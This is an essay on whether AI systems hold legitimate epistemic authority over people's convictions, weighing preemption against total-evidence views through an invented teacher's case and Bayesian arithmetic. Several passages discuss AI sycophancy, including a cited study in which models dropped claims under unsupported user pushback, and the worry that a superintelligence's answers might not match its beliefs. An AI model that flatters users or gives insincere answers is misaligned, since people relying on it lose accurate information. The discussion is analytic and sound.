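# Whether AI has legitimate authority over human beliefs, and how people judge a machine that contradicts them

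## What it means for a machine to have authority over belief

A source has epistemic authority for you when it is so much better placed than you to know about some subject that what it says gives you special reason to believe. Philosophers have long said that people such as doctors and teachers have this authority. Some now say that AI systems have it too, while others object that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to have it. The dispute belongs to social epistemology, the study of how people depend on one another for what they know. According to *Social Epistemology* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the field's fundamental question is arguably when and how far to take people's word for things.

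Take an invented case. Ruth has taught in a primary school for twenty years, and she is sure that a pupil who has fallen far behind does better for repeating the year. She has seen it work. She has argued for it with parents and colleagues, and some forty children have repeated a year on her advice. One evening she puts the question to an AI system. She has grounds to think well of it: on questions about education research that she could later check, it was right about nine times in ten, while her own guesses were right about two times in three. The answer comes back that she is mistaken, and that pupils who repeat a year end up on average no better off than similar pupils who move up. (Whether that answer is correct does not matter to the case.)

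Whether Ruth ought to believe it is a normative question about what she has good reason to do. What people in her position actually do is a descriptive question, which experiments can answer. The word "legitimate" is used in both senses. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay on political power, separates the question of why people put up with others' power over them from the question of whether they should, and observes that the social scientists who study the first rarely engage with the philosophers who study the second. The sociologist Max Weber and his followers call a regime legitimate when its subjects generally accept it, while most political philosophers want to know whether it has the right to rule.

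The same distinction applies to belief. A source has normative legitimacy if it is entitled to Ruth's belief, and perceived legitimacy if people accept that it is. A survey in which most people said they trusted a chatbot would establish only perceived legitimacy. A source can easily have one kind without the other, since people respond to signs of authority as well as to authority itself. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites research on witnesses in which listeners judged an account by how confident it sounded, even when it contradicted itself, and suggests that AI outputs may be compelling for the same reason.

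### Authority, expertise and the right to give orders

The most careful definition of epistemic authority comes from the philosopher Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022). A source is an epistemic authority for a person, in a given domain and at a given time, if the person correctly believes that the source is able and prepared to help them reach their epistemic goals there, and the source has this ability because it is in a substantially better position than they are. These goals may be true beliefs, knowledge or understanding, and a source can be an authority for one without being an authority for the others. The source must actually be better placed, since otherwise a charlatan with a devoted following would qualify. The person must also recognize this, or the virologist beside you on the train would be your authority on viruses even if you took her for a fellow commuter and never asked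 her anything.

"Substantially" rules out near-equals, such as Jäger's example of a source who is right 80% of the time and a listener who is right 78% of the time. Ruth's machine meets this condition. The domain clause means that she can infer little from the machine's good record on education research about its reliability on, for example, employment law. The time clause allows authority to lapse, which matters especially for software because a company can replace the model behind a product overnight, and the record Ruth compiled would then apply to the old model.

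The hardest part of Jäger's definition of authority to apply to a machine is "prepared to help". Jäger grants that people speak of theories and instruments as having authority, but he thinks the authority of persons is arguably more fundamental, since persons produced those things. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts Jäger's definition and argues that some AI systems meet it. He calls them artificial epistemic authorities. He acknowledges that his argument works best if authority depends on reliability and a superior position and does not also require beliefs or an intention to communicate. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) offers a way to interpret "prepared to help" for machines. Philosophers expect a trustworthy speaker to be competent and responsive to the needs of those who depend on her, and the paper looks for structural features of a system that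 could serve the same purpose without assuming that the system has intentions.

On this reading, a system is "prepared to help" Ruth if its makers built it to answer her question accurately and in terms she can use. A sycophantic system, one that tends to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, would fail this test however much information it held. Ruth's machine has contradicted her, which is some sign that it is not sycophantic.

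Expertise is different from authority. Jäger quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's definition of an expert as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people do, and a very substantial number of true ones in absolute terms. A grandmother who explains to a child how fish breathe is an authority for that child but not an expert on fish. Conversely, an expert who cannot or will not make herself understood is not an authority for a layperson in Jäger's sense. An AI system that answered Ruth with a page of regression coefficients would not be an authority for her either.

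Practical authority is the right to tell people what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) contrasts a doctor's diagnosis, which is a reason to believe something, with a practical authority's directive, which is a reason to act. The same person often has both kinds of authority, as when a town gives its fire chief the power to command because of what she knows about fires. But Jäger reports the philosopher Benjamin McMyler's observation that you can obey a practical authority without trusting it to have commanded the right thing, while you cannot believe an epistemic authority without trusting it for the truth. If an education ministry ordered schools to follow the machine's recommendations on repeating years, Ruth would have a reason to comply, but the order by itself would give her no reason to change her mind.

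### Being told, relying and deferring

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean someone's telling you that something is so, taken as a ground for believing it. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that David Hume thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares two cases. If a friend who is a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, you are clearly justified in believing her, but it is much less clear that you are justified if a stranger tells you the same thing.

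Reductionists say you need positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists say you may believe what people tell you by default. Both require that you have no undefeated "defeater", meaning a reason to think the statement is false or unlikely to be true. If the machine's answer counts as testimony, which some philosophers deny, Ruth meets the reductionists' demand fairly well, because she has checked the machine's earlier answers. Her difficulty is that she already had a defeater before she heard this one.

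Trust also differs from reliance. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates this standard distinction, which goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, with the example of a colleague who passes your door every day at five to noon. You start using this as your signal to go and teach. If the colleague does not pass one day, you may be disappointed but have no complaint, whereas you would feel betrayed if the colleague had promised to knock and did not. To rely on something is to depend on it to behave in a certain way. Trust, for Baier, is an attitude towards someone who can let you down. On her account, people can rely on objects but not trust them, so Ruth could rely on a machine only as she relies on a thermometer.

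Nguyen disagrees. He thinks there is a second kind of trust, in which we stop asking whether a thing will do its job, as climbers do with a rope. This fits the way many people use a calendar or a search engine, and it suggests what a contradiction does to someone like Ruth. She may have accepted the machine's answers without a thought until that evening, but now she is asking whether she can rely on it.

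Finally, deferring to a source is different from being convinced by its reasons. If a botanist tells you that the bush by the path is poison oak and you believe it because she is a botanist, you are deferring to her. Then she shows you that the leaflets grow in groups of three, and you identify the next bush yourself. If she later turned out to be a fraud, you could no longer rely on her word about the first bush, but you could still point to the leaves.

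Jäger retells the case of the logician Józef Maria Bocheński, who, like Ruth, deferred even though he had reasons of his own. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński had calculated that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the journey by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor gave no reply, got into his own plane and set off. Bocheński eventually did the same. Jäger contrasts the instructor with schoolteachers and professors, who typically want pupils to see where their own reasoning went wrong.

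A chatbot usually gives reasons for its verdict, which makes it look more like the teacher than the instructor, but accepting those reasons can still require deference. If the machine supports its answer to Ruth with a dozen studies she hasn't read, she is taking its word that the studies exist and found what it reports. Her new belief would rest on an argument that she accepted mostly out of deference.

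### Why firm convictions are the hard case

A conviction is a belief that someone holds with high confidence and that matters to them personally. Most questions people ask a machine don't involve convictions. If Ruth had asked for the boiling point of ethanol, she would have had no view to defend. But she asked about a conviction, so her confidence gives her a reason to doubt the answer and her personal stake gives her a motive.

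When you are sure of something, a source looks less reliable for denying it. Jäger mentions an extreme example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski: a doctor who has always given sane advice tells you to take 4,000 pills a day. Even without a medical degree, you should conclude that she is no longer your authority on medicine.

How much Ruth should change her mind when the machine contradicts her depends on how sure she was to begin with. Suppose the machine is right nine times in ten, errs equally often in both directions, and makes errors that are independent of hers. By Bayes' rule, its denial then divides the odds on her belief by nine. If she began at two to one, which matches her record on such questions, she should end at two to nine, or about 18%. If she began 90% sure, she should end at 50%. If she began 99% sure, she should still be about 92% sure and think the machine is probably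 wrong.

The calculation is sound, but the 99% needs defending. Ruth may know more about this question than about others, since she has watched forty children repeat a year and the machine had no information about them. But she never saw how those children would have done had they moved up, so her experience may have made her more confident without making her more accurate. It is also disputed whether she may include her own confidence in the calculation at all.

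Jäger cites a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Grundmann that laypeople can test a supposed authority without expertise by asking whether other authorities disagree, whether it has made logical mistakes, and whether its claim has false implications in other fields. Ruth can use these tests to catch the 4,000 pills, but she may well find nothing wrong with a competent summary of education research. She would then still have to weigh her own certainty against the machine's record.

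Her motive is simpler. If the machine is right, about forty children lost a year on her advice. That isn't evidence about what repeating a year does, but it gives her a strong incentive to find fault with the answer, and wanting to find fault can feel much like having a reason to.

A machine's authority is harder to establish over moral convictions, which their holders see as matters of right and wrong. Suppose Ruth also believes that a school wrongs a child by making her repeat a year against her parents' wishes. Ruth has no settled answers to check the machine's against, so it lacks the track record that made it impressive on education research. It is also unclear whether anyone should settle a moral question by asking someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that you can plainly learn from a friend that the taco truck is open, but that it is far less clear whether you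 can learn in the same way that eating its carne asada is morally wrong.

### Why the question has become practical

OpenAI's Adam Fry said in an interview that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months, as Schwartz reported in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026). Fry also said its search-like queries equaled about a fifth of Google's volume, but OpenAI did not explain how it compared the two, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Even if only one user in a thousand asked about something they firmly believed, that would be more than a million people.

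Machines have also become better sources. In 2025 Lange argued that some of them outperform human experts, citing the reading of medical scans. The 2024 survey he drew on still listed competition-level mathematics among their weaknesses, but AI systems now write research-level proofs that software can check line by line. This superiority is uneven, and a proof checker doesn't help Ruth. But laypeople can no longer safely assume that the machine probably knows less than they do, and in some fields neither can specialists.

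### Five positions

Preemptionists hold that a recognised authority's verdict should replace your own reasons on the question. Lange formulates this view for AI in order to reject it, and defends a total evidence view, on which Ruth weighs the machine's verdict together with her own reasons. Others deny that a machine can be an authority at all. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, argues that language models cannot form, hold or revise beliefs, and so can neither deserve trust nor fail to deserve it. Pessimists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls them, see something wrong in relying on anyone's say-so about moral issues, which would make such issues an exception however reliable the machine is elsewhere. A fifth position makes legitimacy depend on who controls the machine,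 because epistemic authority, as Jäger remarks, comes with power that its holders can misuse.

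## The case for letting a more reliable machine overrule you

Preemptionists think Ruth should believe the machine and, once she has heard its answer, stop counting her twenty years in the classroom as evidence on the question. Their argument comes from political philosophy, where Joseph Raz used it to explain how anyone could have good reason to obey someone else.

### From obeying to believing

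In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer rests on the normal justification thesis, which holds that an authority is legitimate for you if you will act on the reasons you already have more successfully by following its orders than by working out for yourself what those reasons require. Suppose you want to make money from your shares. If your broker judges better than you do when to sell, you serve that aim by doing what she says. Raz argues that her instruction should also replace your judgment about the sale. If you treat it as one consideration among several, you will sometimes overrule her, and over the years you will make less money.

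Linda Zagzebski extended this argument from action to belief in a 2012 book. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) restates her central claim, the preemption thesis, which holds that an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces my other relevant reasons instead of adding to them. She argues that I can justify treating someone as an authority by judging conscientiously that believing what that person believes is more likely than working it out myself to lead me to the truth, or to give me a belief that will survive my later reflection.

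These two justifications can support different conclusions about a person's convictions. Zagzebski thinks people can sometimes be confident that nothing in the future will overturn beliefs central to who they are, such as moral and religious beliefs, and that each person must decide where to "hold the line". If Ruth's view about repeating a year is part of who she is as a teacher, it might well survive her reflection even if it is false, because the effect of repeating a year on pupils doesn't depend on who she is. Most of the case for preemption therefore appeals to truth.

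Zagzebski also requires what she calls content-independence. Anne Baril's review of the 2012 book explains that if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. So Ruth cannot treat the machine as an authority only on the evenings when it agrees with her. Zagzebski thinks even a GPS system can have this kind of authority, although she grants that human authority is stronger because it involves trust between two people.

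Lange calls the version for machines "AI Preemptionism" and rejects it, but he explains its appeal. Some systems in narrow fields do not tire, give more reproducible answers than people do, and improve faster than a human expert can gain experience. He adds that they operate without social or economic pressures, which is hard to accept for commercial chatbots, whose makers want customers to come back.

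### What the track record shows

Suppose you and a machine answer a long series of yes-or-no questions. The machine is right 90% of the time and you are right 70% of the time, which is close to Ruth's record. Suppose also that your errors and the machine's are independent, so the machine is just as accurate on the questions you get wrong. The questions then divide as follows.

| | You are right | You are wrong |
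|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | 63% | 27% |
| Machine is wrong | 7% | 3% |

With only two possible answers, you and the machine disagree whenever exactly one of you is right, which happens on 34% of the questions. The machine is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, or about 79%. If you always adopt its answer, you score 90%. If you overrule it in a random half of your disagreements, you gain 3.5 points and lose 13.5, which leaves you at 80%. Jäger quotes Raz, who argues that a person who adopts the authority's view makes fewer errors, until their error rate "equals that of the authority".

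The figures of 34% and 79% assume that your errors and the machine's are independent, but the ten-point loss does not. However much the errors overlap, the cases where only the machine is right must exceed the cases where only you are right by 20 points, the difference between your scores. Overruling the machine in a random half of disagreements always loses half of that difference.

You also need to know both track records, and know that they apply to the question in front of you. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) distinguishes expertise from authority on a particular question, which depends on how well founded the expert's belief about that question is. A machine could be right 97.5% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and only 60% of the time on the rest, and still average 90%. If you could tell which questions belonged to the weak fifth, and you answered 70% of those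 correctly, you could reach 92% by trusting yourself there and deferring everywhere else. Raz's thesis allows this, because the machine is less reliable than you on those questions.

The remaining assumption is that you cannot spot the machine's errors. In practice, people overrule a machine when its answer looks wrong to them, which ought to help. But when you disagree, the machine is right 27 times for every 7 times it is wrong, so you gain only if you are almost four times as likely to overrule a mistake as a correct answer. Someone who overruled three-quarters of the mistakes and a quarter of the correct answers would be skilled at spotting errors, but would score 88.5%, which is still worse than never overruling the machine.

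Arnon Keren accepts preemption but argues, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), that Raz's thesis does not carry over to belief in the way Zagzebski supposes. As Zagzebski reports his objection, a shareholder can only sell or not sell, whereas a believer can also suspend judgment. Suspending judgment guarantees a second-best result, since you miss a truth but avoid a falsehood. In the example, believing the machine when you disagree gives you 27 true beliefs for every 7 false ones, so you should suspend judgment only if you think a false belief is almost four times as bad as a true one is good. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too. If the machine can report that the evidence is inconclusive, you do best to believe it when it gives a definite answer and suspend judgment when it doesn't. She concedes that people who hate error more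 than they love truth may reasonably suspend judgment more often.

### Why your own reasons drop out

The numbers so far support adopting the machine's answer, but your own reasons still count if your errors are independent of the machine's. The machine is right in 63 of the 66 cases where you agree, or about 95%, but in only 79% of the cases where you disagree. If you looked only at its record, you would be 90% confident in its answer either way, which is too low when you agree and too high when you disagree. As Jäger reports, the philosopher Katherine Dormandy argues more generally that an authority's word together with a good reason of your own supports a belief better than the authority's word alone.

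To answer her, preemptionists must argue that the authority has already taken your evidence into account. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann do this by arguing that an authority's belief typically gives you reason to think that someone has evaluated your evidence better than you did. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* illustrates this with widgets that look red. If a trustworthy colleague tells you that a red light is shining on them, they may still be red, but their looking red no longer gives you a reason to think so. Philosophers call the colleague's remark an undercutting defeater because it removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

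Grundmann thinks an expert's verdict does the same to a layperson's reasons. Suppose an expert has considered all your evidence and is better than you at judging what it supports. If you weigh that evidence again alongside her verdict, you will end up at least slightly more or less confident than she is. But you already accept that her confidence is more rational than yours, so moving away from it is most likely irrational.

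The calculation changes if your opinion is only a worse reading of evidence the machine has already read, so that it adds no information to the machine's answer. If you score 70%, you then disagree with the machine on 25% of the questions, and it is right in nine out of ten of those disagreements, just as it is when you agree. Being 90% confident in its answer is therefore correct whether or not you agree with it. The full preemption thesis requires this condition, while the simple calculation assumed that your errors and the machine's were independent. Which assumption is closer to the truth will vary from one question to the next.

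Jennifer Lackey, one of preemption's main critics, proposes a compromise in which you adopt the authority's view except when you are sure it is wrong. Hexsel answers in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* that laypeople are often sure of falsehoods, often because they know too little about the subject to doubt them. The Monty Hall puzzle, which Grundmann discusses, is an example. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers to let the contestant switch. Grundmann cites studies in which about 85% of people declined because the two remaining doors seemed equally likely to hide the car. But switching raises the chance of winning from one-third to two-thirds.

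Preemptionists disagree about how far to take this. Zagzebski lets you withdraw your trust from an authority who tells you something outrageous. Grundmann objects that you would be relying on reasons that the authority's verdict had left with no weight. You cannot find out whether your colleague was right about the lamp by looking at the widgets again, however red they look. If Ruth began 99% sure, then by the earlier calculation she could still be about 92% sure after hearing the machine. Grundmann would not let her start from 99% if that figure rested on evidence the machine had already taken into account. In that case, he would have her be 90% sure that she was wrong.

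### Deferring to a superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to an AI that greatly surpasses human intelligence. *Principle of epistemic deference*, an entry on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, summarizes his argument that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.

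A bigger gap in reliability does make overruling the machine harder to defend. If the machine were right 99% of the time and you were still right 70% of the time, with independent errors, it would be right in about 98% of your disagreements. You would gain by overruling it only if you were more than 42 times as likely to do so when it was wrong as when it was right. Hardly anyone could claim to spot the mistakes of a much more reliable machine that well.

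But Bostrom's principle concerns what a superintelligence believes, and people would have to rely on what it told them. Zagzebski faces the same problem with human speakers. According to Baril, she holds that relying on someone's word requires trusting their sincerity as well as their accuracy, and that we may presume sincerity because other people are basically like us and we naturally tell the truth unless we have some special reason not to. Nobody can presume that a superintelligence is like us in this way, so for deference to be "feasible", people would need some other reason to think that its answers matched its beliefs.

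### Reasons the machine does not have

A layperson may know something that authorities have missed, as Ruth does about her forty pupils. If she ignores that evidence, she may end up worse informed than before.

Grundmann's version of preemption doesn't require Ruth to set aside her own evidence. On his account, an expert's verdict replaces your reasons only if you have no reason to think that you hold relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the verdict rests on considerations from outside the expert's field, or that the evidence permits more than one equally rational answer. Ruth has evidence the machine lacks, so she may go on using it. She can also describe the forty children to the machine and ask whether they change the answer. Bocheński's flying instructor made that kind of exchange impossible when he walked off to his plane. If the machine's answer stays the same and properly addresses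 what she said, she no longer has unshared evidence. If the answer changes, she will have to work out whether her evidence changed it or the machine is merely sycophantic.

Constantin and Grundmann also consider an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye one evening. You look up at a clear sky and see nothing. They say you may trust your eyes, because the question has moved from the astronomer's field of authority to one where you are just as good. Jäger finds this odd, since the astronomer would lose her authority over you in the same way if you looked up and saw the comet. This is less odd if authority attaches to methods, as it does in Grundmann's later paper, because the astronomer is then still your authority on predicting comets, though she never was on seeing them.

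These restrictions make preemption more believable but less distinctive. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* criticises such qualified versions and argues that some of them cannot explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority.

Lange thinks AI makes the problem of missed reasons worse. Because a system's reasoning is opaque and its record is impressive, users will assume it has already taken their reasons into account and will defer to it more completely than they would to a person. This is a prediction about behavior, and a preemptionist can answer that such users are ignoring Grundmann's conditions. The seriousness of the problem also depends on the system. A program that receives only a scan has no access to the patient's history, so a doctor who knows this has an obvious reason to keep using what the patient told her. A language model trained on a large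 body of education research is more likely than most human advisers to have covered Ruth's general arguments, but it has less information about her school than the colleague in the next classroom. Lange's worry is therefore more serious for local knowledge than for published arguments.

### Corrupt communities

Lackey's best-known objection concerns people who grew up trusting the wrong authorities. Someone raised among white supremacists will choose white supremacists as her authorities and sincerely judge that believing them is her best route to the truth. If she must then set aside her own reasons, she has no grounds left for doubting them. Jäger points out that these people are not authorities by his definition, because they are no better placed than she is to know the truth. He admits that this doesn't help people who have already chosen the wrong authorities.

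Grundmann replies that preemption takes away only your reasons within the expert's field. You can still use his tests for a supposed authority, such as asking whether others disagree, and those others need not be experts. He imagines an expert in mental arithmetic who is right 90% of the time, and 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time. If all the laypeople independently reach the same answer and the expert reaches another, you should side with the laypeople. On a yes-or-no question, 55 laypeople who are each right 51% of the time would be enough to outweigh the expert if they all independently agreed.

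Someone in an isolated community may have no such outsiders to consult. Grundmann considers a trusted pastor in such a community who teaches that women are morally inferior to men. He accepts that members who have never heard of any disagreement should believe the pastor, and says that rational belief is sometimes misleading. Many people will count this as a reason to reject preemption. Grundmann, however, argues in *Facing Epistemic Authorities* that conspiracy thinking and distrust of experts today come partly from the ideal that everyone should think critically about everything.

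According to Lange, AI makes the trap worse because it can shape what people see without their noticing, and because it lacks the signs people use to spot a bad human authority, such as hesitation, self-doubt or reasoning they can follow. The point about missing signs fits a scan-reading program better than a current chatbot, which often hedges and usually gives reasoning that a user can check for contradictions. Lange himself mentions that language models may change their answers to multiple-choice questions when someone reorders the options. A user can test a chatbot for this in a minute, but it would be awkward to test a doctor the same way.

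His claim that the trap reinforces itself is harder to answer. The 55 laypeople outweigh the expert only because they judge independently. If Ruth asks the same model her question 55 times, she gets little more evidence than the first answer gave her, and models from different companies may share mistakes if they were trained on the same texts. Her colleagues' opinions would be a better check, unless they were also asking the machine.

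Lackey has a related objection about authorities who abuse their position. If a gynecologist assaults patients while assuring them that the procedure is standard, preemptionism seems to require them to believe him. Hexsel replies that it does not, because preemption applies when you find out what an authority believes, and a liar's assurance does not tell you that. This reply is not available for AI Preemptionism as Lange formulates it, because his definition requires users to defer to a system's output and does not distinguish that output from what the system holds to be true. A preemptionist about AI would have to add a condition that the output is honest, and explain how a user could know that it was.

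### Beliefs without supports

Jäger and Dormandy also object that preemption requires you to stop basing a belief on your own reasons, even when those reasons are sound. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger finds this most troubling when you and the authority already agree. If the machine had confirmed Ruth's view, she would have had to base it on the machine's answer instead of on what she had seen.

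Grundmann answers that relying on the expert is safer even then, because a layperson who reads the evidence correctly may have done so by luck. Her reasons also don't vanish when she defers. If you learn that your colleague was lying about the red lamp, you may go back to trusting the widgets' color, and Ruth could likewise return to her own evidence if the machine turned out to be unreliable. It is less clear whether people can set aside reasons that still seem good to them. Zagzebski reports that the philosopher Trent Dougherty doubts anyone can, and she agrees that the psychology needs close investigation.

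Jäger thinks good authorities also try to pass on understanding. Grundmann answers that Ruth should first believe the verdict, then read the studies and practise judging them, without yet relying on her own judgment. Once her conclusions regularly match those of the experts, she has become an expert herself and can base her beliefs on her own reasons.

Lange again thinks machines are worse than people, because a doctor who defers to an opaque diagnostic system gives up her own medical reasoning and gets no reasoning in return. That is true of many systems that read scans, although Bocheński's instructor gave no reasons either. A chatbot gives reasons, and Ruth can apply Grundmann's two steps to them if she is willing to do the reading.

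She may not be, since deferring is much less work. If she stops exercising her own judgment and her accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, overruling the machine in a random half of disagreements will leave her fifteen points less accurate than always deferring, instead of ten. Deferring will have strengthened her case for deferring, and she will be less able to notice if the machine gets worse. Grundmann answers a similar worry, that philosophy would stop if everyone deferred to whoever was slightly better at it. He says that what it is rational for someone to believe is a different question from what is good for inquiry in the long run. On that view, Ruth should believe the machine tonight even if schools would be worse off once every teacher did the same.

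## The case for treating the machine's verdict as one piece of evidence

Defenders of the total evidence view think Ruth should weigh the machine's verdict alongside what she already knew. Few people would object to that as a general policy, but it is hard to decide how much the verdict should count against her twenty years in a classroom. Without some way of settling that, Ruth could believe whatever she liked and claim to have weighed the evidence.

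### Deferring by default

In Lange's version of the view for AI, you defer to a system that has qualified as an authority unless one of four exceptions applies. You may hold back if the question is outside the domain where the system has proved itself, if the system shows bias or keeps making the same errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees with it, or if you have reasons it plausibly did not consider. In the last case, you can put your reasons to the system and ask again, or weigh them against its answer yourself.

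Lange thinks this policy would help doctors and other specialists keep their skills, since they would have to stay alert for exceptions. He also uses it to argue for human oversight without relying on moral or political values, because someone has to be able to notice when an exception applies. The policy covers only systems with sustained accuracy in their domain, and their users need ways to keep checking them and to find out when an exception applies. In his view, few systems met that standard, though some that read medical scans came close.

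His rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. When no exception applies, users defer to the machine, and their earlier reasons don't affect what they end up believing. Grundmann, a preemptionist, also lets Ruth use evidence the machine lacks, so the two philosophers would give her much the same advice about her forty pupils. The remaining disagreement is over reasons the machine has already taken into account, such as the standard arguments for repeating a year. Grundmann gives Ruth's own assessment of those arguments no weight, while a strict total evidence theorist gives it as much weight as her track record with such assessments justifies.

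### What the weighing comes to

Bayes' rule shows how much that is. In its odds form, the rule for a belief that the machine denies is:

odds after the denial = odds before it × (chance of a denial if the belief is true ÷ chance of a denial if it is false)

For Ruth's machine, the fraction in brackets is 10% ÷ 90%, so its denial divides her odds by nine and lowers her confidence from 99% to about 92%.

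But suppose she reviews the beliefs about teaching that she once held just as firmly and has since been able to check, and finds that only 70% were true. If she starts from that figure and applies the same rule to the same machine's verdict, her odds fall from 7:3 to 7:27, and she ends at about 21%.

| Confidence before the denial | After a denial by a 90% reliable machine | After a denial by a 99% reliable machine |
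|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 95% | 68% | 16% |
| 90% | 50% | 8% |
| 70% | 21% | 2% |

If Ruth's starting confidence equals the machine's reliability, their disagreement leaves her as likely to be right as wrong. She may still think she is probably right only if convictions like this one turn out true more often than the machine's answers do.

This narrows the dispute with preemption a good deal. If Ruth starts from 70%, both sides tell her to believe the machine, and they differ only over whether she should be 79% or 90% sure of its answer. If she is entitled to start from 99%, a total evidence theorist lets her keep her belief, while a preemptionist might not. So the two sides are arguing about whether she can trust her confidence in this particular case.

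Lange's other exceptions also make sense as changes to the odds. If a second authority, equally reliable and independent, agrees with Ruth, it multiplies her odds by nine and returns them to where they started. If the question lies outside the machine's tested domain, nobody knows what number to divide her odds by, and the right one may be close to one. Bias matters even when the overall record is good. Suppose the machine is biased against educational methods, wrongly rejecting 18% of those that work and wrongly endorsing only 2% of those that don't. If half of all methods work, it is still right 90% of the time, but its denial would lower Ruth's confidence from 70% to 30% instead of 21%.

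### Evidence the machine did not have

The exception for missed reasons looks like a loophole. Lange asks only that you have independent reasons the system plausibly did not take into account, and almost anyone with a conviction can meet that condition. A man who is sure his knees ache before rain has forty years of observations that no machine has taken into account. If such evidence were enough to let you keep your belief, the rule would rarely apply.

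It is enough only to reopen the question. The man still has to weigh his evidence, which can be both private and weak. Its strength depends on how much more likely he would be to have it if his belief were true than if it were false. Ruth saw pupils do better in their second year with the same material. Most children would, so she would probably have seen this even if repeating the year did them no lasting good. If what she saw was 95% likely if she is right and 80% likely if she is wrong, it would raise her confidence from 21% to about 24%. To get from 21% back to even odds, she would need evidence almost four times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. Records of similar pupils at her school who had moved up might supply it, but observing another forty children in the same way would add little.

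She also has to avoid counting her classroom experience twice. Her 70% came from other firm beliefs about teaching, and presumably most of those rested on classroom experience too. She can raise that figure only to the extent that this belief is better supported than the others were.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes what to do when you trust an adviser's judgment but know something she doesn't. Suppose a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that you have been seeding the clouds. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or go back to your own guess. In symbols, your probability of rain should be P′(rain | X), where P′ stands for her probabilities and X for your extra information. Elga calls this treating someone as a guru. Applied to Lange's exception, it means that you can ask the authority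 what it would conclude given your extra evidence, but you may still have to accept the answer.

You would have to imagine the forecaster's reply, but Ruth can ask the machine again, though it may change its answer just to agree with her. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models through 2,310 scripted conversations in which a simulated user objected to the model's answer without giving evidence. The objections ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65% of responses, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in only 0.8% of responses, while DeepSeek 7B, a much smaller model, did so in 40%. Newer models have since replaced both. Some of the dropped claims may have been wrong, but the objections didn't show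 that they were.

These rates affect what Ruth can learn when a model drops its claim. Suppose good new evidence would make either model do so eight times in ten. GPT-5.2 would then be 100 times as likely to drop its claim after good evidence as after an empty protest, and DeepSeek 7B only twice as likely. If Ruth doesn't know how easily her machine drops a claim, she can open a new conversation, leave out her own opinion, and describe the forty children as pupils at somebody else's school.

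### Whether your certainty counts

Philosophers have argued for years about whether Ruth may start from 99%, though they mostly consider disagreements between two people. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, divides them into a conciliatory camp, which thinks disagreement should often make you much less confident, and a steadfast camp, which is more willing to let you stay as confident as you were. He thinks the camps differ over whether you may use your own reasoning about the disputed matter to judge how credible the other person is.

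Christensen's independence principle holds that when someone disagrees with you, you should assess their opinion "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind [your] initial belief". Otherwise you could always dismiss disagreement, even as a layperson disagreeing with an entire profession, by arguing that your belief is true and that anyone who denies it is therefore mistaken.

Conciliation, or moving toward the view of someone who disagrees with you, is most attractive in simple cases. Suppose you and a friend each work out how to split a restaurant bill in your heads, as you have often done, with equally good records. You calculate that each share is $43, and she calculates $45. Even most philosophers who defend standing firm in disagreements concede that you should now be about as confident in her answer as in yours.

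Extreme confidence seems to be different. Suppose you worked out the bill on paper, checked it, redid it several ways on a calculator, and got $43 every time. Your friend seems to have been just as careful, but she says $45. Many people feel you should hardly change your mind, and some philosophers take this to refute independence, since you seem to be dismissing her answer because you are sure of your own.

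Christensen agrees that you should hardly change your mind but explains it differently. Two careful people who check a simple sum this thoroughly almost never get different answers, so something odd must have happened. One of you may be joking, or drunk, or only pretending to check. You can rule out most of these possibilities for yourself more confidently than for her. This argument doesn't depend on the $43 figure, and you could have made it before the bill arrived. It relies on facts about how you reached your answer, which is consistent with independence.

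Ruth may therefore appeal to how she formed her belief, but her method was much weaker than it felt. Working a sum by pencil and again by calculator can expose a mistake in either. Observing forty children didn't provide that kind of check, because without a comparison group each child left the same gap in the evidence. She is as confident as someone who has checked a sum many times, but her evidence is closer to that of someone who has done it once in their head. That makes 70% a much more defensible starting point than 99%.

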